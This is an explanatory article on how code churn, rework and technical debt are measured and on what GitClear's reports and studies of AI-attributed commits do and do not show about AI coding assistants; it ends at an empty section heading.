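# Code churn, rework and technical debt in measures of AI-assisted output

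## Code churn, rework and technical debt, and what they cost before AI assistants

AI coding assistants are programs that write or edit source code at a developer's request, from finishing one line to carrying out a whole task. Companies and researchers mostly measure their effect by counting what people deliver with them, such as lines of code, finished tasks and experiments, or the hours they save. But software keeps costing money after delivery, because people have to correct it, rewrite it, sometimes undo it, and work around its weak spots. Code churn, rework and technical debt are names for parts of that later cost. Software engineers were trying to measure them long before assistants existed, and the newer numbers are hard to interpret without the older ones.

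Suppose a developer needs ten hours to write an export button for a reporting tool by hand, and five hours with an assistant. The assisted version is 500 lines long. Within ten days a colleague finds that it fails on large files, and the developer spends three hours replacing 150 of the lines with 150 new ones. The speedup was 2 on delivery day, but the correction brings the total to eight hours and the speedup down to 1.25, assuming the handwritten version would have needed no correction. It would probably have needed some. If that had taken an hour, the fair comparison would be eleven hours against eight, a speedup of about 1.4. Counting lines written would also mislead, because the developer wrote 650 lines to end up with 500, so the faulty version would count as 30% more output than one that worked the first time.

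### Commits, reviews and two kinds of speedup

Most measurements of this kind start from version control, the software that stores a project's code and the history of its changes. A commit is one recorded change, with its author, its time, and the lines added and removed. A pull request is a proposed change that other people review before it is merged into the shared codebase. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier merged change. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and each static analysis warning flags a probable bug, a security hole or a breach of good practice. Code complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. The best-known version, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through a piece of code, so each added "if" raises it by one.

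These records give several measures of later work. Code churn is the share of newly written lines that someone changes or deletes soon afterwards. A common window is two weeks, which GitClear, a code-analytics company, uses in its yearly counts. The survival rate is the share of delivered work still in use after a stated period. The export button has a churn of 30% and a survival rate of 70%. Rework is the time that people spend correcting, redoing or undoing delivered work, including changes that reviewers ask for. The export button needed three hours of it. Duplication means identical or nearly identical blocks of code in several places, so a bug in one copy usually needs fixing in all of them. Maintenance is all the later work that keeps accepted code usable.

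People calculate a speedup in one of two ways. A time ratio divides how long a task takes without the tool by how long it takes with it. An output ratio divides what a person or team delivers in a month with the tool by what they would have delivered without it. The two can differ widely for the same tool and the same person. For example, if a developer spends two days of a five-day week writing code and the other three on meetings, reviews and planning, an assistant that halves the writing time gives a time ratio of 2 for writing. The old week's work now takes four days, so the output ratio is 1.25. An output ratio can also be too high, because people with a fast tool take on small jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and a count of tasks counts each one as a full task. Percentages can also mislead, since "50% less time" is a speedup of 2 while "50% more output" is a speedup of 1.5.

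Either ratio is a gross speedup if it counts only work up to delivery. It is a net speedup if it also counts debugging, review, discarded work and maintenance, both with and without the tool.

### Cunningham's debt metaphor

The most influential way of describing these later costs is the programmer Ward Cunningham's debt metaphor. In *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, a list of his own work, he notes that he introduced it in a 1992 experience report at OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming. The report was about WyCash, a program for managing financial portfolios. He compared releasing the first version of some code to borrowing money. A small loan lets a team work faster, provided that the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. He warned that if the team doesn't, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." He later recalled that he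 needed to explain to his boss why the team kept reworking the program, and chose a financial comparison because the product was financial software.

In the debt metaphor, the principal is the rewrite that the team has put off, and the interest is the extra effort that every later task takes until the rewrite happens. If a shortcut saves four days and then adds half a day to each later change in that part of the program, the saving is gone after eight changes, and the team still owes the rewrite. The interest depends on how often the team works on the code. A clumsy module in the middle of a busy product may add work every week, but it adds none if nobody opens it again.

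Cunningham used the term for first-time code, which its programmers did not yet fully understand how to write. *Managing Technical Debt*, a 2012 article in *Communications of the ACM*, extended it to shortcuts of many kinds that engineers take under pressure from ship dates, tool costs or missing skills. In *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch gave the developers they studied Steve McConnell's definition, which covers any design or construction approach that is expedient now and makes the same work cost more later. They also cite a narrower definition by Avgeriou and colleagues, which limits the harm to internal qualities of a system, chiefly how easily people can maintain and extend it. Here the term means what these definitions share, which is shortcuts in code that save time now and make later changes slower.

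In *Technical Debt*, the software engineer and author Martin Fowler sorts debts by whether the team took them on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. He also thinks the comparison with a loan misleads people about timing. In his view, neglecting design speeds up delivery only briefly, and it starts to slow teams down within weeks rather than months. If he is right, much of the extra work caused by the debt falls in the period when a company would still be counting the speedup as a gain.

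Technical debt is hard to see because the time a shortcut saves is recorded at once, in the finished task and under the name of the developer who finished it, while the delays it causes later are not recorded separately. These delays, the interest on the debt, slow down other tasks, often ones that belong to other people. If a colleague's shortcut makes a two-day job take three days, the records show only a three-day job.

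Besker and her colleagues interviewed twelve developers and four managers. Outside the study, none of the developers had tracked the time they lost to technical debt, and none of the companies had a clear strategy for dealing with it. The developers still had a fair idea of how much time they lost, but their managers knew much less about it. One developer thought it was natural to lose a quarter of one's time when working with old code. A manager asked about the same fraction called it unacceptable and said he would have wanted to know.

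### Working time lost to debt

That fraction came from a diary study. In October and November 2016, Besker and her colleagues sent 43 developers at six companies a short survey twice a week for seven weeks, asking each time what share of their working time since the last survey they had wasted because of technical debt. They collected 473 answers. The mean was 23.1% and the median 17.1%, because a minority with heavy losses pulled the mean up. The most common range was 0 to 10%, while six developers reported wasting more than half their time.

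A developer's company explained a fifth of the variation in lost time, with company averages running from 18% to 52%. The type of system explained a third, while experience, education and programming language explained little. Developers linked the lost time mainly to extra testing, extra analysis of existing code and extra restructuring. On 24% of the occasions, they reported that existing debt had forced them to add new debt. More than half of those answers were "to a very little extent", and developers answered "to a great extent" on only 3% of all occasions.

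Besker and her colleagues then repeated the study with 47 developers at a German company, this time asking about one major work item per week. Over 177 items, the mean loss was 28.5% and the median 20%. The 28.5% can't be used to check the earlier 23% directly, because the reported items took up only 58% of the developers' time and nobody recorded what happened in the rest. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Technical Debt Cripples Software Developer Productivity* (2018), also gives 23%, but it uses the same 43 developers and so adds no separate evidence.

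Estimates of the loss depend a good deal on how people are asked. In a previous survey by the group, 258 practitioners estimated from memory that they lost 36% of development time, and a white paper by the payments company Stripe put the loss as high as 42%. Reports collected every three days or so gave much lower figures, though from different people. These were still self-reports, from developers who had just read material explaining technical debt, at companies the researchers chose from among their industrial partners.

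To say that debt wasted two hours, a developer must guess how long the same task would have taken in a codebase without debt. The survey also did not measure the time that the original shortcuts had saved, so its 23% estimate of wasted time does not show that a team that had never taken a shortcut would be 23% ahead.

### Defects and slow work in poor code

Another approach is to compare source files rather than rely on developers' opinions. In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) scored 30,737 source files from 39 proprietary codebases in 14 programming languages. They used Code Health, a proprietary metric that runs from 10 (good) down to 1 and penalises problems such as oversized classes and duplicated code. Files at 8 or above count as healthy, files below 4 as alert, and the rest as warning. They then matched the files with six to twelve months of records from Jira, a system in which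 teams log bugs and tasks.

The time spent on a file is measured from when a developer moves a Jira issue to "In Progress" until the last commit that mentions the issue. If there are several commits, the interval before each one counts toward the files in that commit. A file's total is the sum over all its finished issues.

| Files | Number | Defects per file | Average time per issue (minutes) | Average longest time (minutes) |
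|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 7,816 | 15,112 |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 13,935 | 34,025 |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 17,545 | 129,940 |

Alert files had 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and their issues took 124% longer. Issues in warning files took 78% longer than in healthy ones. The longest issue in alert files took about nine times as long as the longest in healthy files. This last column may matter most to a planner, because it suggests that poor code causes occasional very long delays more than a steady slowdown.

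These large gaps call for some caution. An average of 7,816 minutes is more than five days round the clock, so the measure is evidently elapsed time and includes nights, waiting and other work. All files in one commit receive the same time, even if the developer spent nearly all of it on one of them. Among healthy files, the standard deviation of the time per issue is almost three times the mean, and Tornhill and Borg class the difference in average time as a small to medium effect. Defects are counted per file with no allowance for length, and the score marks files down for oversized classes, so part of the fifteenfold gap may arise only because low-scoring files tend to be longer. The alert group is also small, at about 1% of the files.

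It is also unclear what causes what. As Tornhill and Borg note, a file may have many defects because its code is poor, or its code may be poor because developers have patched so many defects in it. Some parts of a program are also just hard, and hard problems lead to tangled code, bugs and slow work together. All the codebases came from users of CodeScene, the product that computes the score and the company Tornhill works for, and the paper gives no selection criteria, for confidentiality reasons. The study does show that poor scores, defects and slow work occur in the same files across many companies. That is a good reason to worry about tools that might lower code quality, but it doesn't justify multiplying an assistant's output by 124%.

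### Debt in machine learning systems

Ordinary quality scores measure code, but *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that much of the debt in AI research lies elsewhere. The paper draws on experience with live systems at Google and describes how debt builds up, without counting it. It covers the kind of software used to train and test AI models, and explains why many quick experiments can leave behind expensive maintenance work.

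The paper begins with entanglement. The weight a model gives each input signal depends on the others, so if the values of one signal shift, the model's use of all the rest may shift too. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also applies it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection. Even correcting an error can make predictions worse. If a model has adapted to a badly calibrated signal and another team fixes the signal without notice, the predictions get worse and somebody has to find out why. In conventional software, a programmer can often use a clean interface to keep a change from affecting other code. An interface doesn't contain these changes because the dependence runs through the data.

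Abandoned experiments also create technical debt. The easiest way to try an idea is often to add a conditional branch to the main production code that runs the new method when a flag is on. Each branch takes little work to add because none of the surrounding machinery has to change. But people forget to remove the branches, and ten on/off flags already allow 1,024 combinations, more than most teams will ever test. Sculley and colleagues observe that a system often uses only a small subset of its possible branches, and that many others may have been tried once and abandoned. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

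Technical debt also builds up in configuration. A large machine learning system has settings for which inputs to use, how to select data, how to train and how to check the result, and in a mature system the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code. The settings may have to account for an input that was logged wrongly for four days in September, another that does not exist before a certain date, and a third that makes training very slow without extra memory. Researchers tend to treat configuration as an afterthought and seldom review or test it, and an error can waste a long training run.

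Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt is a metaphor without a unit. Instead of a metric, they offer questions such as how easily a team can test an entirely new approach at full scale, or how quickly a newcomer gets up to speed. They warn that a team's speed is not evidence of low debt, since moving quickly often creates debt whose full effects appear only with time. They want teams to reward people for deleting features and reducing complexity as much as for improving accuracy. Counting rewritten lines as waste conflicts with this, because a researcher who removes a failed experiment within the week adds to churn and lowers the survival rate.

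### Churn as a warning, and as ordinary work

There is solid evidence that heavily changed code is more likely to have defects. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had about 45 million lines and compiled into 2,465 binaries, the program files that a computer runs. For each binary, they computed eight relative measures, including added and changed lines as a share of all lines, the share of files that changed, and the number of changes per changed file. They used these measures to try to predict defects per thousand lines.

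A model that used raw counts of change explained only 5% of the variation in defect density, while one that used the relative measures explained 81%. Nagappan and Ball also fitted the relative model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict defect density in the rest. The predicted ranking closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). The relative measures also correctly classified binaries as fault-prone or not fault-prone in 89% of cases.

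Part of the contrast is probably arithmetic. A raw count of changed lines grows with the size of a binary, so there is no reason for it to track defect density. The share of changed lines has the same denominator as defect density, which can by itself make the two correlate. The data also come from a single, very large system in a phase with few new features. Nagappan and Ball claim only to have found a predictor, which managers can use to decide where to send testers. The design doesn't show whether changing code less would have produced fewer bugs. Their churn also differs from the two-week kind because it covers all change between two releases, including wholly new code.

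They point out that change does not come only from bug fixes, so they included the ratio of changed lines to deleted lines, which is high when a team is building something new. Churn over two weeks is ambiguous in the same way. Some of it is waste, as when a developer merges code that does not work and then rewrites it. Some is a normal part of programming, as when developers write a rough version to understand the problem and then replace it, or a customer sees the first version and asks for something else. A reviewer's request for a clearer structure also causes churn, but it improves the code. Cunningham's advice to ship early and repay the debt promptly with a rewrite would produce high churn in a team that followed it to the letter. Very low churn may mean that the code is excellent or that the team never repays its technical debt.

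Assistants make churn even harder to interpret because they shorten the time it takes to produce a draft. A developer who used to think for an hour and write once may now generate three versions in ten minutes and keep the third. Churn goes up if the discarded versions are committed, but each discarded line took less work to produce. Whether they are committed depends on habits unrelated to quality, since a person who commits every few minutes leaves more rewriting on record than one who commits once a day. Nagappan and Ball had the same problem with overlapping edits that a programmer made between checking a file out and checking it back in. A two-week count also misses a serious flaw that surfaces in the third month. Telling waste from iteration requires something beyond the line count, such as the hours spent, a revert, a linked bug report, or a look at what the change was for.

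### Separating a tool's effect from everything else

Even a measure that everybody trusted would leave the question of cause. A team that adopts an assistant in March and has more churn in June may also have started a new product in April. Researchers who cannot assign tools at random often deal with this by difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters over the same period. It needs four numbers. Here they are average commits per project per month, invented for the purpose:

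| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the assistant | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Similar projects that did not | 18 | 24 | +6 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Adopters' monthly commits rose by 12, from 20 to 32, while non-adopters' rose by 6, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 6 commits a month. This assumes that adopters would also have gained 6 without the assistant, reaching 26, which makes the effect a 23% increase. Comparing adopters only with their own earlier output would give 12, and comparing the two groups only in the later period would give 8. The same subtraction can be applied to warnings, churn or complexity to estimate the assistant's drawbacks.

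This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the assistant. But projects may well adopt an assistant just as they are about to get busy, in which case the estimate includes a surge that was coming anyway. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in the months before adoption, which can reveal a bad comparison but can't prove that the assumption holds. The result also depends on whether one expects equal percentage growth or equal steps. With equal percentage growth, the adopters would have gone from 20 to 26.7, and the gain shrinks to 20%. Finally, some comparison projects with no visible trace of an assistant will have developers who use one privately. If those developers speed up too, the method subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure.

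## GitClear's counts of rewritten and duplicated code, 2024 to 2026

The widely quoted figures on code churn since AI assistants arrived come from GitClear, which counts changes in its customers' code and in large open-source projects. The counts are unusually detailed, and several began to worsen at about the time assistants became common. It is much harder to establish that assistants were the cause, because the figures include no comparison group of non-adopters.

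### How GitClear classifies a changed line

Version control software usually reports a change as lines added and lines deleted. If a developer cuts a twenty-line function out of one file and pastes it into a shared one, the record shows twenty deletions and twenty additions, as though somebody had thrown code away and written more. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, describe a finer scheme. Harding is GitClear's chief executive and Kloster its chief technology officer. Their software puts every changed line into one of seven classes:

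| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added | New content that isn't an edit of an existing line | A new function |
| Deleted | A removed line that nobody restores for at least two weeks | An old function that a developer drops |
| Moved | The same content, cut and pasted into another file or function | A date formatter that goes into a shared module |
| Updated | An existing line with about three words or fewer changed | A new file name in one line |
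| Find/replaced | The same text replaced in three or more places | A renamed variable |
| Copied | Identical content committed to several files or functions in one commit | The same check in two functions |
| No-op | Changes to spacing or line numbers only | A re-indented block |

GitClear excludes no-op lines and automatically generated files, which leaves a little under half of a conventional line count. The shares of the other six classes add up to 100%.

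Churn is a separate label that can apply to added, deleted or updated lines. A line counts as churned if its author commits and pushes it and someone then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) gives the formula for a single commit as the number of lines that change again within 14 days, divided by the total number of lines the commit changed. The rule is inexact because Harding and Kloster write "substantially revised" in one place and "updated" in others, and in their scheme an update can be a three-word edit. Churn values also depend slightly on the algorithm Git uses to match old lines with new ones. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), switching the algorithm changes the value for between 1.7% and 8.2% of commits.

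GitClear measures duplication in two ways. The first, the share of copied lines, counts only repetition within one commit, so it misses a block pasted in from last year's code. Harding and Kloster thought the true volume of copying might be double what they measured. The second, added in later reports, counts duplicated blocks of five or more repeated lines.

### Churn to 2023, and the 7.1% that was a projection

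The January 2024 report covers 153 million lines of code changed between 2020 and 2023. About two-thirds of the data came from companies that agreed to share it anonymously, and the rest came from open-source projects, mostly run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

| Year | Lines changed (millions) | Churned lines (millions) | Churn | Moved | Copied | Repositories | Committers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
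| 2020 | 23.2 | 0.77 | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 497 | 12,761 |
| 2021 | 36.6 | 1.33 | 3.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 643 | 17,577 |
| 2022 | 41.1 | 1.63 | 4.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 993 | 18,446 |
| 2023 | 53.4 | 2.95 | 5.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 1,294 | 21,700 |

Churn rose by about 9% a year until 2022 and then by 39% in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The share of revised lines that were less than two weeks old also rose, from 65% in 2022 to 71% in 2023.

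Harding and Kloster projected churn of 7.1% for 2024, double the 2021 level, and put the doubling in their abstract. They got this figure by asking an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the values for 2022 and 2023. Two points cannot determine a quadratic, which has three coefficients, and the model's projection was a straight line. Churn had risen by 1.56 percentage points, from 3.97% to 5.53%, and another 1.56 gives 7.09%. The model's output, which they print in the appendix, includes a warning that a regression on two points can lead to large errors.

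According to *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, GitClear's 2025 report measured churn at 5.7% for 2024 and revised the 2023 figure from 5.5% to 4.5%. Churn rose again, by about a quarter on the revised figures, but remained well below the projection.

Others have nevertheless reported the projection as a measurement. DevClass, a news site for developers, wrote in its article on the 2024 study that churn was "now at 7.1 percent". Larridin, a company that promotes its own framework for measuring AI's effect on developers, gives 7.1% as the churn rate for 2025 and attributes it to the 211 million lines of the 2025 report, whose data end in 2024. It also lists moved code among the categories that grew with AI, although GitClear found that moved code fell steeply.

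### Copied lines overtake moved lines

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million lines of code, from January 2020 to December 2024. Its main finding was that copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Bowley's *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* gives the moved share for 2024 as under 10%, down 44% in a year. The earlier linear projection for 2024 was 13.4% moved and 11.6% copied. Moved code fell much faster than projected, and churn rose more slowly.

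GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse because developers typically move code to gather it into a module that several features can share. This is reasonable, but the definition of moved code allows little change in content. An assistant that rebuilds a function in a new file and changes a few names produces deleted and added lines, even if the codebase ends up just as well organised. Test code often repeats the same setup lines, and Harding and Kloster say it probably affects the share of copied lines.

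The figures for duplicated blocks of code are hard to reconcile. GitClear's page for the 2025 report advertises "4x more code cloning". LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), an article for engineering managers, gives an eightfold rise during 2024 and a prevalence ten times that of two years before. The next report, which GitClear produced with GitKraken, a company that sells its own developer analytics, gives a rise of only 81% from 2023 to 2026. An eightfold rise in one year and an 81% rise over three cannot both hold for the same measure on the same repositories unless duplication fell sharply after 2024, which nobody has reported.

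GitClear's 2026 report covers 623 million code changes. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the report's main results. Moved code was down 70%. Changes to code untouched for over twelve months, which GitClear calls legacy refactoring, were down 74% since 2023. Calls from new code to other functions fell by 35%, which is consistent with developers writing new code alongside existing code instead of building on it.

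GitClear also found 47% more of what it calls obfuscation, or error masking. It counts constructs that stop a program from failing visibly, such as blocks that catch an error and carry on, or placeholder functions. For example, a shop's program that fails to find a price might show zero instead of stopping, so the problem surfaces only when a customer orders at that price. Harding worries that maintainers must later work out which of these checks somebody added for a reason and which an assistant added to be safe. That is technical debt in the ordinary sense, but careful programmers also catch errors, and the count doesn't separate careful error handling from error masking.

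Churn was less prominent than in the 2024 report, which had led with it. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat."

### Heavy users, light users and nine times the churn

GitClear's yearly counts do not show who used an AI assistant, but the company later began to collect usage data directly from the makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) compares 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial teams between September and December 2025, grouped by how heavily the developers used AI. Its main output measure is Diff Delta, GitClear's own score for durable, substantive code change.

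| Per developer per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Diff Delta in test code | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Colleagues' review time (minutes) | 133 | 416 | 482 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per commit | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Harding summarises this as 4 to 10 times as much durable code, with more than 9 times as much churn among regular users. The last row of the table divides his churn figures by his commit figures, and the difference is smaller. Regular users churned nearly twice as many lines per commit as non-users, and power users about a third more, though there were few power users.

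The number of churned lines can grow much faster than their share of all changed lines. Suppose a developer changes 1,000 lines a month and rewrites 40 of them within two weeks. With an assistant, the same developer changes 8,000 lines and rewrites 360. Churned lines have increased ninefold, but the churn share has risen only from 4.0% to 4.5%. In GitClear's yearly data, churned lines more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from 0.77 to 1.63 million, while the churn share rose from 3.3% to 4.0%, because the total number of changed lines grew by 77%. The number of churned lines is more useful for planning work, since someone has to do the rewriting, but the share is a better guide to whether each new line is less reliable than before. Harding compares the 9.4-fold churn figure with a 4.2-fold rise in a composite output score and concludes that churn outpaced output by a factor of 2.2. This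 adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't give the churn share, which would require the total lines each group changed.

Harding attributes most of the gap to the kind of people who use AI heavily, rather than to the assistants. He thinks they are more often senior engineers, who touch more of the codebase and push code with less review. They are also more often at startups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at large enterprises. And people tend to use AI in weeks when they are already productive, with few meetings and a new feature to prototype. According to GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, seniority in this study was inferred from behaviour, not measured.

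The non-users also look unusual. Harding puts a typical contributor at 8 commits a week and notes that regular users make almost three times as many, but non-users made only 4.3. Some of the fivefold gap in commits therefore probably comes from comparing busy programmers with people who write little code.

To better isolate the effect of the tools, Harding compared each developer's output with the same week a year earlier. Regular users produced about 25% more than they had a year before. GitKraken reports gains of 3% for non-users, 12% for light users and 85% for power users, again from a small sample. Subtracting the non-users' 3%, as in a difference-in-differences analysis, leaves a gain of about 22 percentage points for regular users.

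This is much better than the raw comparison, but it can overstate or understate AI's effect. If developers use AI most in busy weeks, their heavy-use weeks in 2025 will tend to be busier than the same calendar weeks in 2024, even if AI has no effect. The comparison would also count any gain from a promotion or a new project in between as a gain from AI. But many of these developers probably already had an assistant in 2024, and for them the 25% measures only the gain over older tools and lighter use.

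The 25% gain and the ninefold churn in the study's summary can't be weighed directly against each other, because the first compares people with themselves and the second compares different people. The ninefold figure therefore has the same selection problem as the fourfold output gap, which shrank to 25% when people were compared with themselves. Harding is accordingly cautious about causation: "If AI use doesn't actively induce churn, it at least accompanies it."

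Selection can also distort the figures for review time, which rose 3.1-fold among regular users, less than their output did. GitKraken takes this as a sign that AI-assisted code is in better shape when it reaches review. But power users opened fewer pull requests than regular users, and Harding suspects that some of them push code with less review, which would look like efficiency in these data.

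### From a trend to a cause

Harding and Kloster supported the link between assistants and churn with a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot adoption. The correlation uses only four yearly points, and the adoption figures are guesses (zero until 2021, 10% in 2022, 30% in 2023). Almost anything that grew over those years will correlate with churn, including the number of repositories in GitClear's dataset, which does so at 0.94.

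The repositories in GitClear's data changed in kind as well as in number. The data had 27 committers per repository in 2021 but only 17 in 2023. Most of the shift came in 2022, when GitClear added 350 repositories but fewer than 900 committers. Small projects may well rewrite, move and copy code at different rates from large ones, with or without AI. GitClear published these counts so that others could judge the data, but its yearly percentages do not adjust for them. Following a fixed set of repositories from year to year would remove much of the problem. The mix of repositories matters most for legacy refactoring, since a project less than a year old has no code that has gone untouched for twelve months.

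Some of the timing also fits poorly with assistants being the cause. The share of moved code fell by about 17% in each of 2022 and 2023, although GitClear's estimate of Copilot use tripled between those years. Bowley still thinks the figures look bad for AI, but suggests that layoffs in the technology industry could explain part of the decline. Tidying may be the first work a team postpones after losing people.

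GitClear's figures for the same year also differ between publications. The October 2025 column in the table below comes from LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, a set of GitClear slides.

| Churn in | January 2024 report | 2025 report | October 2025 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.0% | | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 4.5% | |
| 2024 | 7.1% (projected) | 5.7% | |
| 2025 | | | 5.1% |

The slides show churn rising by half between 2022 and 2025, but the rise is 28% when measured from the 4.0% that GitClear first reported for 2022. Comparing the 2025 figure with the 5.7% for 2024 would suggest that churn was falling. A different set of repositories or a different counting rule could explain these discrepancies. The slides' other shares for 2022 are within half a point of the original ones, so the revision mostly affects churn.

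The base year has also shifted. Harding and Kloster took 2021 as the year before AI, the slides start from 2022, and the 2026 data start in 2023, which the first report had already described as a year of red flags. The 2026 figures omit any earlier change, so they may understate the full change since assistants appeared. Correcting for this would favour GitClear's argument, so not every flaw in the series is a source of exaggeration.

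The company also has a commercial interest. Harding and Kloster close by recommending developer analytics tools, "including GitClear", and readers must give a business email address to get the 2025 report. GitClear (2025) listed ways to frame that report for the public, among them "The year that copy/paste won." Harding answers that GitClear's goal is "measurement without predetermined conclusions" and that its earlier findings had been closer to those of AI's sceptics than to those of its boosters. The January 2026 study partly supports him, since it reported a real gain from AI and reduced its own most dramatic number. But a company that sells measurement benefits from any finding of large effects that can't be seen without measurement, whether those effects are good or bad.

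GitClear's handling of other people's results is a more concrete reason for care. LeadDev reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in 2024 that delivery stability fell 7.2% for every 25% increase in AI use. GitClear's framing notes describe this finding as an 8% increase in defects, and Harding's 2026 study describes it as roughly 15% higher defect rates.

The trends may still be real. The fall in moved code is large and appears in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports and in the slides, and a change of sample is very unlikely to explain all of it. But GitClear's yearly data include no comparison between code written with an assistant's help and code written without it. Harding concedes that the reports before 2026 relied on long-term correlations.

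A rough calculation suggests that the 2026 trends cannot come from AI-assisted commits alone. GitClear classes about a quarter of commits as AI-assisted. If those commits were the same size as the others and moved no lines, and everyone else kept working as in 2023, the share of moved lines would fall by 25%, but it fell by 70%. Either AI-assisted commits are several times larger than the rest, or GitClear misses a great deal of AI use, or people have also changed how they work when not using AI. Researchers who compared open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor found no significant change in duplication. Others have labelled individual commits as AI-written to track those lines separately.

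## What becomes of AI-written commits in public repositories

Some coding assistants, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's agent, are often named as author or co-author in the commits they make, so anyone can later check what happened to those lines. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these credits to collect 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. They identified the problems each commit introduced and checked whether they remained in the latest version of the code.

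### From a signed commit to a surviving problem

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub's public event records from January 2024 to March 2026 for four kinds of trace left by AI tools: the account that pushed a change, the author's name, the author's email address, and a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. They kept repositories with at least 100 stars and scanned the full history of each. Of the 29 tools that left traces, they studied the five with more than 10,000 commits. The analysis covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and excludes tests, documentation and generated code.

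To decide whether a commit introduced a problem, they ran static analysis on each file it touched, as the file stood just before and just after the commit. Inserting ten lines at the top of a file moves every old warning down by ten, so they first paired warnings across the two versions that had the same rule and message and roughly the same position. A warning found only in the later version counted as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed. Any warning found only in the earlier version counted as fixed. The test for "introduced" is stricter because a fix can be anywhere in the file, and deleting a bad function also counts as fixing its warnings.

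They then ran the same tools on the latest version of each file, tracking renames, and looked for the same warning in similar surrounding code. They counted the problem as surviving if they found a match and as gone otherwise, whether somebody had repaired it, rewritten the feature for other reasons or deleted the file. The scan also covered all branches, the parallel versions in which developers try out changes, so some of the commits may never have reached the main version, and their problems would count as gone too.

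Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. All 99 commits that they could verify came from the AI tool the study had named. Of 99 reported problems, about one in seven was a false alarm, and the study correctly identified whether a problem had survived in 85% of cases.

### What the commits introduced and what remained

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problems, but those commits introduced a total of 484,366. The average is 1.6 problems per commit across the whole collection and 17 or 18 among the commits that introduced any, so the overall average describes almost none of the commits.

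Most of the problems (89.3%) were code smells, weaknesses that make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The most common was an overly broad error handler, which can hide failures just as the error masking that GitClear counts does. Another 6.0% were correctness problems, and more than four-fifths of these were references to variables that the tool could not find defined. In Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping project, the coding agent Devin wrote a call that passed an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed it 42 days later. The remaining 4.7% were security problems, most often unsafe handling of file paths.

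| Tool | Commits | Commits with at least one problem | Problems per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

The table doesn't reliably show which tool writes the best code. Gemini's commits were the most likely to contain a problem, but Claude's contained the most problems on average. Liu and colleagues think the differences may come from how and where people use the tools. A tool that people mostly use for small corrections would look cleaner than one they use to build whole features.

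The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, though the looser test for fixes may account for the small difference. They introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present at the end. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months, and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, the oldest would have the lowest survival rate. One explanation for the pattern is that developers fix most problems early and rarely get to the rest. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, removed an unused variable the day after Claude had added it. In December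 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever, and the problem was still there when the study ended.

Liu and colleagues conclude that AI-generated code can bring long-term maintenance costs, and the surviving problems are good evidence that it does. But they studied only AI-written commits, and people also leave behind unused variables and careless error handlers. Without the same count for human commits, it is unclear whether 9.1% or 22.7% is high.

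### The same repositories, with human code beside it

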